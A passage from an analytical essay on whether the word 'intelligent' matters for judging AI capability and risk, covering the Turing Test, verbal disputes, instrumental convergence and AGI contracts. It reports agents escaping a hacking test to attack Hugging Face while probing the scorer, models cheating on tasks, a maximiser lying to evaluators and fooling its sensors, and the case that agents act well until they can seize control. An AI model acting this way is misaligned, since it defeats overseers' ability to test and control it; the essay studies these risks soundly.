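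Even these figures are too low, because interrogators don't have to make sense. Jones and Bergen found that those who typed something strange, such as random letters, were among the most accurate, so interrogators would soon identify a machine whose table covered only sensible messages. With 26 letters and a space, there are about 10^429 possible messages of 300 characters, and more than 10^1717 sequences of four such messages.

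In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), the computer scientist Stuart Shieber worked out the physical limits on how much information space and time can hold and how fast a machine could retrieve it. He concluded that no memorising machine could pass a test longer than a few seconds, as he explains in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015).

This strongly supports Copeland's reply that the table refutes a definition of thinking but not a criterion for use in the actual world. LLaMa-3.1, one of the machines that have passed, has 405 billion parameters, far too few to hold even the table with 10^40 entries. It must produce most of its replies by some more compact method.

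A machine may pass the test by some method other than thinking. It only has to convince real interrogators, who miss things, and a few tricks may be enough. According to *Learning to Play* (2026), the program that won the first Loebner Prize contest, in 1991, misled people partly by imitating human typing errors. Copeland's reply rules out one way to pass without thinking, and longer games with better interrogators should rule out others, but nobody can be sure of having ruled out all of them.

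The reply doesn't answer Block's main point either. He was defending what he called psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the processing that produces it. He thought two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible situation, yet only one of them be intelligent. An imaginary table is enough to make that point. The sceptic in the 2023 exchange could use the same argument, since the complaint about "code" that maximises a utility was also about what happens inside the program. But Block's example doesn't show that maximising is an unintelligent kind of processing, because a pure maximiser predicts the results of its actions and compares them, which is much more than searching a list.

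### The Chinese Room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with an English rulebook for matching Chinese characters with other Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rules to produce answers as good as a native speaker's. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing more than this, so running a program can't be enough for understanding. *Evaluation of the Hierarchical Correspondence*, a review of ways to compare brains with AI, credits Searle with the point that the Turing Test observes behaviour and doesn't measure understanding.

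The usual reply is that Searle is only one part of the room. The whole system of person, rulebook and notes might understand Chinese, just as a brain can understand English although no single nerve cell does. Searle answered that if he memorised the rulebook and left the room, he would be the whole system and still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his memorised rules might support a second mind, whose knowledge he couldn't report in English.

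That answer sounds strange, but so does the story, because the rulebook would have to be vast and Searle would have to follow it impossibly fast. Our intuitions about such a person are weak evidence either way. The argument also matters less for pure maximisers than it may seem, because Searle grants that the answers are as good as a speaker's. If he is right, a paperclip maximiser might understand nothing and still make just as many paperclips.

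### A pure maximiser plays the game

None of these researchers tested a pure maximiser, but we can work out what one would do. Suppose a paperclip maximiser can imitate a person well enough to win 70% of its games, and that trying uses computing time worth 5 paperclips. Whether it tries depends on how many paperclips a win would bring.

| What happens if it wins | Expected paperclips if it imitates a person | If it admits to being a machine | Likely result |
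|---|---|---|---|
| Its owner gives it wire for 1,000 paperclips | 0.7 × 1,000 − 5 = 695 | 0 | It wins |
| Nothing | −5 | 0 | It loses |
| Its owner takes fright and removes 1,000 paperclips' worth of wire | 0.7 × (−1,000) − 5 = −705 | 0 | It loses |

The program has the same goal and abilities in each case, and nothing restrains it. Its result changes only because its owner reacts differently. Jones and Bergen similarly observe that language models without any prompt would fail "for trivial reasons" such as admitting to being AI systems.

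The chess program Stockfish would fail the Turing Test because it can't converse, but the paperclip maximiser might fail because it has nothing to gain by passing. We can therefore infer little about the maximiser's intelligence from a failure. This fits Copeland's reading, in which a machine needn't pass the test to think.

A win would be more informative, because to win reliably against good interrogators the program would have to use language well, know a great deal about ordinary life and predict how people will react. On Copeland's reading it would also count as thinking, and the sceptic would have to give up the claim that a program that only maximises utility can't be intelligent. A sceptic who agrees with Block could still object, because *Turing's First Imitation Game* (2026) points out that the game tests what a machine's search produces, not the search itself.

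Passing the test would also show that a machine can keep up a conversation for 15 minutes without trying every possibility, since it has to answer in time on real hardware. It would therefore meet Newman's demand for a solution within a reasonable time.

The Turing Test would not reveal whether the program could question its goal. Müller and Cannon might want the interrogator to ask whether it ever doubts that its work is worthwhile. A person would probably say yes, so a maximiser trying to pass would say yes too, and might invent details to support its answer. Häggström's argument implies that it could fully understand such doubts and still keep making paperclips.

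The game is also a poor way to tell whether a program has side constraints, and it can favour a program without them. Suppose two maximisers have the same goal and the same skill, but one has a rule against lying. In 19% of games, the interrogators in San Diego asked players directly whether they were human. The honest program would have to admit that it was not, or evade the question, while the other could lie and win. Jones called the test "a game about lying for the models" in an interview for UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. But a loss doesn't prove that a program is honest, because a program with no rule against lying will also tell the truth when it has no reason to lie.

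Turing's substitution gives the critic and the sceptic a result they can both accept without agreeing on what "intelligent" means: interrogators chose GPT-4.5 with its persona as the human in 185 of 254 games. But the sceptic was worried about whether the program was useful and safe, and typed conversation is weak evidence about either. The program in the paperclip workshop could assure an interrogator that it would never release the guard. Its owner would learn more by testing whether it does so when given the chance, with nobody near the machine.

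## Is the disagreement only about a word?

The workshop's owner could run that test without deciding whether the program is intelligent. Perhaps the critic and the sceptic disagreed only about how to use the word "intelligent". Philosophers have a fairly simple way to check.

### Barring the word

The philosopher William James told a story about a man walking round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving to stay on the opposite side from him. Some people were arguing about whether the man goes round the squirrel, and James told them it depended on what they meant by "goes round". The man is north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, so in one sense he goes round it. But he is never behind it, so in another sense he doesn't. Everyone already knew where the man and the squirrel were, so once the two senses were separated, they had nothing left to argue about.

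In *Verbal Disputes* (2011), the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a word means. It is partly verbal when they also disagree about something else. The same sentence can start a verbal dispute between one pair of people and a substantive one between another pair, so whether a question is verbal depends on who is arguing and what they already agree on.

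People often can't say exactly what they mean by a word. Chalmers therefore offers a method that doesn't require them to define it.

1. Bar the disputed word and its obvious synonyms.
2. Look for a sentence in the remaining vocabulary that the parties still disagree about, and that is part of the original dispute.
3. If there is one, the dispute is not wholly verbal, and the parties can argue about that sentence instead. If there is none, the dispute was verbal, apart from some rare exceptions.

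Roughly, the new disagreement is part of the old one if settling it either way would lead reasonable people to agree about the original sentence too. Two people who disagree about whether a man is a murderer may find that they disagree about a question of fact, such as whether he used the knife. Astronomers who disagree about whether Pluto is a planet may agree about its size, shape and orbit. They might still disagree about whether science should respect tradition, but settling that would help only by telling them how to use the word "planet", so Chalmers doesn't count it as part of the original disagreement.

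In *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements*, Cohnitz (2020) writes that the right response to a merely verbal dispute is to declare it over.

### Other ways to replace a word

In *Taboo Your Words*, Yudkowsky (2008) recommends a similar method, named after a party game in which players describe a word without saying it. In his example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. Once they stop using the word "sound", Albert says that the tree causes vibrations in the air, Barry says that nobody hears anything, and they no longer disagree.

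Barring a word can also expose a disagreement. Yudkowsky guesses that at least half of a group of futurists would predict artificial intelligence within thirty years, but that they might turn out to expect very different things if they had to describe it without the usual words. Chalmers lets the parties coin new terms if they stipulate what each one means, but Yudkowsky warns against inventing any new name and wants people to describe what they would observe and how the thing works inside.

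The philosopher Rudolf Carnap wanted to improve vague words instead of abandoning them, which he called explication. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* gives the example of "planet", which astronomers redefined in 2006 as a body that orbits the Sun, is nearly round because of its own gravity, and has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit. Carnap wanted a replacement to be similar to the old concept, more exact, more fruitful in research and, if possible, simple. The replacement may still depart from ordinary usage, as it did when biologists stopped counting whales as fish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* explains that there is no single correct explication, and that different purposes may call for different replacements.

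Carnap distinguished a stronger sense of "confirmed", in which evidence makes a claim likely, from a weaker one, in which evidence only makes the claim more likely than before. In the earlier example, a win in the imitation game raised the probability that a machine could think from 10% to 19%, which confirmed the claim only in the weaker sense.

Legg and Hutter's formula is easiest to defend as an explication of "intelligence", a more exact replacement for the everyday concept. An explication can depart from ordinary usage, as biologists did when they stopped counting whales as fish, so the formula's low score for Deep Blue doesn't refute it. Its dependence on a reference machine is a more serious problem, because it makes the formula less exact, and exactness was the reason for having a formula.

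The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept only changes the subject and does not solve the philosophical problem. Carnap answered that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when stated more clearly.

Strawson's objection could be made to Turing, who also replaced a vague question with a clearer one and expected disagreement about whether it was a suitable substitute. In *Turing's Conceptual Engineering*, Miłkowski (2022) reads the 1950 paper as an attempt to revise the concept of thinking, and mentions the defence that a topic can stay the same while the concepts used to discuss it change. But Carnap's method produces a new concept with rules for its use, while Turing produced a test that a thinking machine might fail. Miłkowski thinks the test worked mainly as a thought experiment. Readers who could imagine a machine passing it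 would find it harder to insist that thinking can't be mechanical.

Like Chalmers and Yudkowsky, Turing told people to set a word aside and consider something they could observe. But he didn't look for what his opponents would still disagree about once the word was gone. Jefferson could have accepted the result of every game and still denied that the machine felt anything. Turing also hid the machine's workings, which Yudkowsky would want people to describe. He left the verdict to an interrogator, whose own idea of what a thinking person sounds like would affect the result.

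### The maximiser without "intelligent"

To apply Chalmers's method to the pure maximiser, we have to bar the words "intelligent", "clever", "smart", "stupid", "wise" and "rational". Without these words, the main positions are roughly as follows.

- **The sceptic:** a program that maximises a utility without constraints would push its target past the point where that helped its builders. They would find it useless before it became dangerous, and nobody has to build it.
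- **The critic:** a program that only searches for the best-scoring action can already beat everyone at chess. One that could act in the wider world would use every means available, which is what would make it dangerous, and people are trying to build such machines.
- **Barak:** a machine that could outplan people in nearly every field would see the danger of pursuing one goal to the extreme, and would hold back.
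- **Bostrom:** such a machine could have almost any final goal and never give it up.

The people in this dispute agree on more than one might expect. The sceptic granted that someone might build an unconstrained optimiser, and compared it to a gun without a safety, which implies that it could be dangerous.

| Claim | Do they agree? |
|---|---|
| Stockfish beats every human player | Yes |
| Somebody could write an optimiser with no side constraints or regularisation | Yes |
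| Running a powerful one would be reckless | Yes |
| Broad skill at finding means brings reflection on ends | No |
| It would fail its builders before it became dangerous | No |
| People would build it, knowingly or by mistake | No |

The three remaining disagreements are all substantive, but not all of them are about whether the program is intelligent. Both sides cared whether anyone would build such a program, but that is a separate question, because nobody would think a program more intelligent just because somebody had decided to build it.

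It matters in part whether the program would work. The sceptic said the complaint was about usefulness, so if the program served its builders well, the sceptic might no longer have a reason to withhold the word "intelligent". But if it was useless to them, the critic would probably still call it intelligent, because an autonomous drone can be superb at reaching targets that its owners never meant it to attack. Their remaining dispute would be verbal, about whether "intelligent" implies "useful".

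The question that comes closest to passing Chalmers's test is whether a machine that is good at finding means will also reflect on its ends. Suppose everyone agreed that any machine able to outplan people in nearly every field would come to question its final goal and act on the answer. A program that could never question its goal in this way would then be less capable than people in many fields, and both Barak and Bostrom could deny that it was highly intelligent. If everyone agreed instead that a machine with that planning ability could keep its goal forever, Barak could deny that it was highly intelligent only by making reflection part of the definition of intelligence.

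Chalmers suggests using subscripts for cases like this. We can let intelligence₁ mean broad skill at finding means to a given goal, and intelligence₂ mean the same skill together with a readiness to question the goal. Everyone can agree that a paperclip maximiser lacks intelligence₂, but they still disagree about whether a machine could have a great deal of intelligence₁ without intelligence₂. Müller and Cannon argue that the standard argument for extinction risk equivocates because it needs intelligence₂ in one premise and intelligence₁ in the other.

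So the dispute over pure maximisers is partly verbal. Wang's dispute with Legg and Hutter over AIXI looks more thoroughly verbal. Without the word "intelligent", both sides can agree about how AIXI would choose, what it would need and how well it would do. They would still disagree about which definition of intelligence would better guide research. That is a serious question, and *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that without a clear notion of intelligence, different research programmes can't easily build on one another's results. But like the question of tradition and Pluto, it is about how people should use a word.

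### "Not intelligent", but super-efficient

In an older forum discussion, one participant described a conversation they had had several times. Somebody says that a smart artificial intelligence would surely be able to tell right from wrong, since people can. The participant asks them to forget the word "intelligence" and describes a paperclip maximiser. The other person answers that such a machine would not be truly intelligent. When the participant dismisses the question of definitions, the other person grants that the machine could still be very dangerous because it is super-efficient, which is what the participant means by "superintelligent".

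A single exchange settled the verbal part of the disagreement. The two people meant different things by "intelligent" and agreed that the machine, as described, would be dangerous. But the conversation began with a different question: whether a machine good enough at planning to take over the world would also learn right from wrong and act on it. The participant never answered that, and only described a machine for which right and wrong made no difference. Someone could accept that whole description and still expect real machines to be different.

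Some people who worry about AI make a similar move, preferring to call it a "really powerful optimization process" so that nobody will expect it to be humanlike. One objector in the discussion compared this to renaming the Moon the "Giant Heavenly Gouda Ball" because "Moon" is too vague. Everybody agrees that the Moon is giant, heavenly and a ball, but the new name is no evidence that it is made of cheese. Another objector said that one might as well call the machine "scary AI" and agree that it is scary by definition.

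The objectors were right that a new name can't support a claim about what machines will do. A defender fairly replied that the name "artificial intelligence" also leads people to assume something like a human mind. Yudkowsky's rule against new names would require both sides to describe the machine without using either label.

One objector asked for such a description, which revealed a further disagreement. A real machine has no direct access to the number of paperclips that exist. If it relies on its sensors, it might put one paperclip in a box of mirrors and report infinitely many. Suppose the workshop program counts paperclips with a camera. It can make 1,000 real ones, or arrange mirrors so the camera sees 10,000. If its utility function counts what the camera sees, it will choose the mirrors. If the function counts the paperclips that the program's model of the workshop predicts, the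 mirrors have almost no utility, because the model predicts they will add no paperclips.

The first participant replied that a machine with an accurate enough model could use it to check what each action would really lead to. They also asked why machines that preferred to fool themselves would all do so before they could hurt anyone. Neither side proved its case, but they were now arguing about how a machine's goal connects to the world, which engineers can investigate. The answer also affects whether a pure maximiser would work, since a program that fools itself with mirrors would not make the paperclips people want.

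### Where the method runs out

Chalmers's rare exceptions involve words that may have no simpler substitute. Two people can agree about every consequence of an act and everyone's reasons for it, and still disagree about whether it is right. If we bar "right", they will say "ought", and if we bar that too, they may have no way to state their disagreement. Chalmers doesn't take this to mean they agree, because he thinks they may have reached a "bedrock" concept, one so basic that nobody can explain the dispute in simpler terms. He suggests that "conscious" may express another, though he admits that people who think consciousness consists entirely of certain abilities will disagree.

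"Intelligent" is probably not a bedrock word, since people can say so much about a machine's abilities without it. But some people use it to imply other ideas that may be bedrock. Jefferson wanted a machine to feel the emotions in its sonnet, and if he couldn't use the word "think", he would still ask whether the machine was conscious. The dispute about reflection has a similar difficulty, because Müller and Cannon ask whether a machine would find out that its goal was not worth pursuing, and "worth" may be as hard to replace as "ought". Part of their dispute with Häggström avoids this problem, because we can ask whether a machine that outplans people would replace its final goal without first deciding whether it ought to.

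Chalmers also warns that some verbal disputes matter. Lawyers have to decide what counts as murder, and people may regard an act very differently if their community calls it "torture". He thinks we can reasonably argue about what a word ought to mean when the choice has such effects. He calls these arguments the "ethics of terminology", a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Charles Peirce.

"Intelligent" is usually a compliment, and some people also treat intelligence as a reason to give a being moral consideration. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) describes the dispute over the word as a conflict of values between people who want a high-performance tool and people who want to understand and recreate the human mind. Someone who refuses to call a paperclip maximiser intelligent may know exactly what it can do but not want to praise it or suggest that anyone owes it respect.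 Barring the word would not change that person's mind, but it would let them say openly that they think the machine deserves neither. Someone else could then agree with them about what the machine can do and still disagree about whether it deserves respect.

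## Does the label matter for judging capability and risk?

People can judge whether a machine is safe to be near without deciding whether it deserves respect. The rocket car would have killed its driver whatever it was called. But some contracts and laws depend on terms such as "AI" and "artificial general intelligence" (AGI), so people argue about which machines the terms cover because money or legal duties may depend on the answer.

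### The argument for danger without the word

Someone who thinks a pure maximiser would be dangerous can state the case as three conditions.

- The program is good at finding means in many areas, including ways round people who try to stop it.
- Its goal leaves out human welfare.
- It has access to the world, for example through a computer network, money, machinery or people who do what it asks.

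None of these conditions mentions intelligence, so the argument avoids Müller and Cannon's charge of equivocating on that word. A program that fails to meet any one of them is also much less dangerous. Stockfish has a goal that leaves out human welfare, but it is good only at chess and can only choose moves. The workshop program controls a machine that could injure someone, but it can't plan anything more ambitious than releasing the guard.

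The conditions alone don't explain why the program would harm anyone. A machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand on an island has no obvious reason to harm people elsewhere. People who expect it to do so usually rely on an idea called instrumental convergence.

### Instrumental convergence

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some subgoals help with almost any final goal. Omohundro and Bostrom proposed the best-known examples, which include staying in operation, keeping one's final goal, and acquiring resources and information. Staying switched on and having more computers would help the sand counter count more grains and the paperclip maximiser make more paperclips.

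The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, treats many of these subgoals as ways of seeking power. He says the argument that this tendency would lead to catastrophe needs two further premises. One is that developers could not be very confident, before releasing an agent, that they had trained the tendency out of it. The other is that a power-seeking agent with superhuman abilities would be disastrous for people, because of how it gained power, how it used that power, or the loss of human control itself. Tarsney is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, since training such tendencies away may turn out to be fairly easy.

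Two philosophers questioned the starting point in 2024. According to Tarsney, Gallow accepted that some subgoals are convergent but did not think power was one of them. Thorstad examined several mathematical proofs that agents tend to seek power and argued that they don't show what people take them to show. Tarsney agrees that the proofs rest on narrow assumptions. One assumes a world divided into separate regions, each with particular rules for how its resources produce more. Proofs this narrow give only limited support to a claim about nearly every goal in a wide range of situations.

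Tarsney's own version starts with an expected-utility maximiser, whose situation he models as a tree of choices and chance events with a limited number of outcomes. Because the agent's goal is unknown, he assigns utilities to the outcomes at random, favouring no outcome over another and ruling out no pattern of preferences. Roughly, a subgoal is convergent if an agent with a random goal is more likely than not to pursue it.

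Suppose an agent can reach three outcomes, A, B and C, and each is equally likely to be the one it values most. One action lets the agent choose between A and B later, and the other commits it to C. The agent will take the first action two times in three. If that action kept open 99 outcomes out of 100, the agent would take it 99 times in 100.

This seems to support the idea that agents will tend to seek power, but Tarsney also proves that we often can't use it to predict anything. Suppose one action would give an agent control of a steelworks and another control of a hospital. Each would let it do things that the other would not, so we can't say which gives it more power without knowing what it wants. He shows that such cases arise for any notion of power that is convergent in his sense.

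The prediction becomes firmer when an agent has a good chance of absolute power, because an agent that can bring about any outcome can bring about its favourite. A small calculation shows why the chance of success matters. Suppose that an agent can leave things alone or try to take complete control. Success gives it its favourite outcome, worth 1, and failure means that somebody switches it off, worth 0. Leaving things alone is worth some number between 0 and 1, and we consider every number equally likely because we don't know the goal. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its expected utility is

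p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so the agent makes the attempt whenever leaving things alone is worth less than p. With a 5% chance of success, 5% of the possible goals favour the attempt, and with a 95% chance, 95% do. A weak agent and a strong one with the same goal may therefore behave very differently, and an agent's good behaviour while it is weak is poor evidence of what it would do later.

These results apply most directly to pure maximisers, because Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility. He doubts the common argument that any sufficiently optimised system will end up doing so. Developers also train systems towards particular behaviour instead of drawing goals at random, so some goals may be far more likely than others. Instrumental convergence is a reason to check for power-seeking in a capable agent, but we can't use it to predict how often we will find it.

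### Thresholds for what a model can do

AI companies already base some safety decisions on what a model can do. OpenAI classifies its models by their ability to carry out cyberattacks, and GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, was the first it placed at the highest level, Critical. According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, a model at this level can find unknown weaknesses in well-defended systems and build working attacks on them, largely by itself. On one hacking test Astra scored 100%, while OpenAI's previous leading model for such work scored 5.5%. OpenAI trained the public version to refuse advanced cybersecurity tasks and gave a small group of trusted defenders less restricted access.

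Anthropic has similar thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. In June 2026 it judged that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help attackers who already had ample resources, but that the model had not reached its CB-2 threshold, which concerns novel weapons.

Two people can accept all of this even if one thinks the models are brilliant and the other thinks they only imitate their training data. They may still disagree about how much help is "significant" or what counts as "largely by itself", but they can design a test. Someone who wanted to restrict only "truly intelligent" models would first have to settle a dispute about intelligence that has gone on since 1950.

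These thresholds mainly concern the first of the three conditions, skill at finding ways to reach a goal. The restrictions they trigger limit the third, access to the world. We learn much less from the thresholds about what a system is trying to achieve.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke out of an OpenAI test of their hacking ability and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be mainly trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

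Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release* reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the incident a "legitimate AI safety accident and alignment failure". OpenAI shut down parts of Astra's training in response, although Astra was not involved.

METR asked what the agents did, how they worked together and what they were after, and it could answer without deciding whether they were intelligent. Its conclusion about the scorer suggests what to protect. If the agents had only been looking for the answers, their developers might have solved the problem by storing the answers somewhere safer. An agent trying to find out how its work is scored may search any system that could contain that information.

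The incident also looks like a small case of instrumental convergence. Knowing how the scorer works helps an agent get a high score on almost any task, so agents with very different tasks could all have reason to find out. It resembles the over-optimisation in the electricity grid example, where the program altered its own test, though the agents didn't need to be pure maximisers to do damage. The incident doesn't show that they would have sought power in general, and METR had to infer their goals from what they did and wrote.

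### Measuring behaviour also needs definitions

The critic's advice to ask what a machine does is good, but people can also disagree about how to describe what it does.

METR often reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 METR put the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it counted the attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

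Suppose a model attempts ten tasks. It completes four honestly, gets a passing score on four by cheating, and fails two. Its success rate is 40% if we count cheating as failure, 80% if we count it as success, and 67% (four out of six) if we leave those attempts out. An employer should use 40%, because the model did only four of the jobs properly. A safety team should look closely at the four attempts where it cheated, because finding a way round a test takes skill that the model might use elsewhere.

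A different problem is that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 depended on the harness, the software that connects a model to a test. In this benchmark, a model must work out the rules and aim of unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. Human testers solve essentially all of them. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. According to Business Standard, the first discards the model's internal reasoning after each move, while the second lets the model keep it. With the second harness, Astra also used fewer moves than the typical human tester on 96% of the levels.

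The model was the same in both tests, so a more capable Astra can't explain the gap. The testers counted different amounts of the equipment around the model as part of it. Astra scored lower when its reasoning was discarded after every move, which would also make a person worse at most games. The standard harness allows a fairer comparison between companies because every model works under the same conditions. But the higher score is a better guide to what Astra could do in practice, as long as real users can also let it keep its reasoning.

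OpenAI has since proposed another way to measure models. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on "how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" and for safeguards at successive capability thresholds. It suggested basing the thresholds on other evaluations together with perplexity, which it described as "our closest approximation of model IQ". Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text:

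Perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p)

where N is the number of tokens in the text and p is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next. If the model always gives the right token a probability of 1/8, its perplexity is 8. Lower is better.

Barak's figures for two sizes of GPT-3 suggest that a small difference in perplexity can accompany a large difference in ability. They convert to a perplexity of about 7.1 for the smaller model and 5.6 for the larger, a fall of only about a fifth, but the larger model was far better at three-digit subtraction. Anyone who set a limit between those two values would have separated the models, but could not have learned from the perplexities how they differed at subtraction.

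According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published figures, because they come from its internal code. Human perplexity would be a strange place to set a limit, because language models are probably already better than people at guessing the next token. OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether developers can still monitor a model's behaviour, which is closer to what a safety team needs to know.

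### Would "power" be a better word?

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that discussions of AI's effects should focus on power, meaning the ability to change one's environment, rather than intelligence. In this sense, a crude program that controls a dam has far more power than a very skilled planner with no access to anything. People can also limit a machine's power directly by deciding what it may access.

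This is a good way to think about permissions. The owner of the workshop can reduce the program's power by bolting the guard in place, without knowing anything about the program's abilities. But a machine's power today may be a poor guide to its power next year if it is good at acquiring more. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not supposed to have access to it, and they gained access because they were skilled enough to break out. So we still need to measure skill, whether or not we call it intelligence.

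"Power" also needs a definition. Tarsney's steelworks problem applies as much to people comparing machines as to machines choosing between actions. If one system can move money and another can design drugs, there may be no answer to which has more power until we say what we are worried about.

### Contracts that depend on a word

For several years, OpenAI and Microsoft had a contract in which the term "AGI" affected large payments. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that do most economically valuable work better than people can. According to press reports repeated in Tech Trenches' *OpenAI Changed the AGI Deal. Then Declared the Era*, the companies' 2023 contract instead defined it by whether OpenAI's systems could generate at least $100 billion in profit. These tests could easily give different results. A company might earn that much from entertainment without automating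 most work, or it might automate most work and give the system away.

In October 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it. Microsoft (2025) said that OpenAI would continue sharing revenue until the panel verified AGI, and that some of Microsoft's exclusive rights would also last until AGI. Under those terms, the panel could not have dismissed the meaning of "AGI" as a sterile debate, because its answer would have determined how long the revenue sharing lasted.

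The companies removed this dependence six months later. Under the terms OpenAI (2026) announced in April, its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft has a non-exclusive licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal* confirms that the AGI clause is gone. Temtsin and colleagues cited this contract in August as an example of why people need a way to decide what counts as AGI, but by then the example was out of date.

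But the term "AGI" may have mattered in another deal. In February 2026, CNA's *Amazon's $50 billion OpenAI investment may depend on IPO or AGI* relayed a report that Amazon would invest $15 billion at once and another $35 billion only if OpenAI reached an AGI milestone or moved towards going public. Reuters could not verify this, and Tom's Hardware's *Amazon invests $50 billion in OpenAI* described the milestone as "as-yet-undefined". Amazon had paid the whole amount by the end of July, according to TMTPost's summary of its quarterly filing, *亚马逊完成对OpenAI总计500亿美元全额投资*. The filing still described a public share sale as a future possibility. We don't know whether Amazon dropped the reported condition, considered it met, or never had it in that form.

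When money depends on a vague term, the parties to a contract can appoint someone to decide what it covers or replace it with something easier to check, such as a date. OpenAI and Microsoft tried the first approach in their contract, then switched to the second.

### Is Astra an AGI?

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the Astra press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When journalists asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring that it had achieved AGI, Brockman said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term. Days earlier, Altman had called it "a very poorly defined term" at best.

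Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither he nor Brockman gave a definition, a test or a standard of evidence. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that "declaring victory without a definition simply muddies the waters", as Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* reports. Marcus offered his own ten-point definition, and Astra met one or two of its points.

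Chalmers's method of barring the disputed word works well here. We can instead ask a factual question based on OpenAI's charter: can Astra do most paid work better than people, without supervision? The launch figures don't show that it can. Astra scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks, and 41.4% on a test of automating multi-step work. Tech Trenches notes that the launch materials left out GDPval, OpenAI's own test of economically valuable tasks in 44 occupations. Even a high GDPval score would not settle the question, because its tasks are short and most jobs go on for months.

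Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that the organisers of the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark don't regard a perfect score as proof of AGI, because its puzzles, unlike the world, are closed and predictable.

The declaration also had no obvious legal effect. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that Astra's review in the United States was voluntary and that the European Union had no check before release. The Critical rating, by contrast, limited who could use Astra's most dangerous abilities, and Brockman could call Astra an AGI without changing those limits.

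### Words in law and policy

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 depends on definitions, although it avoids the question of whether machines are intelligent. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The preamble excludes programs that only follow rules written entirely by people.

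Suppose the workshop's owner could buy either of two controllers. One estimates from past batches how likely each speed is to produce a large batch, and releases the guard. The other follows a rule somebody typed in to "release the guard if the order is large". The Act would probably treat the first as an AI system but not the second, though both are equally dangerous to the worker. Other safety laws may cover the second, but a lawyer still has to know which definition applies.

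The Act also sets stricter duties for the most capable general-purpose models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if training it took more than 10^25 calculations, and regulators can add other models. The number of calculations is much easier to check than intelligence, but it is only a proxy for capability. A developer with a more efficient training method could stay below the threshold and still produce a more capable model than older ones above it.

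Wording can also influence policy before anyone drafts a law. *AI is Like…*, a review of how metaphors for AI affect policy, lists 55 metaphors, including "optimization process", "tool" and "alien". Artists suing the developers of image generators called the programs "sophisticated collage tools", which suggests copying. Others compared the programs to an art inspector who takes measurements, which suggests that training them might be legal.

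The two metaphors in the 2023 exchange differ in a similar way. A gun without a safety sounds like a faulty product that its maker could fix by adding a part, while a rocket with no off switch sounds like something that people must stop before anybody lights it. Someone who had heard only the first might support a different policy for the same program than someone who had heard only the second.

Some experimental evidence suggests that such differences matter. *AI is Like…* describes a 2011 study in which people read about crime as either a "beast" or a "virus". Those who read about a beast were more likely to recommend tougher law enforcement, while those who read about a virus put more emphasis on measures like those used in public health. Most people in both groups still favoured law enforcement, so the metaphor changed only the size of the majority. The study was about crime, and people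 might react differently to descriptions of AI, especially if they already have firm opinions about it.

The review's historical evidence is broader but harder to interpret. In the Soviet Union, official philosophers rejected comparisons between people and machines, and researchers came to treat computers as aids to human thinking rather than as machines that think. The Soviet Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987, several years after the United States began a $1 billion programme to build "machines that think". The label may have affected what researchers worked on, but the same political campaign discouraged both the label and the research.

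### Which decisions need the label?

Whether we can drop a word such as "intelligent" or "AGI" depends on what we have to decide.

| Decision | Can we drop the label? | What we need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to give an agent access to the internet | Yes | What it did in tests, and what it could reach |
| Whether to restrict a model's hacking abilities | Yes | What it can break into, and how much help it needs |
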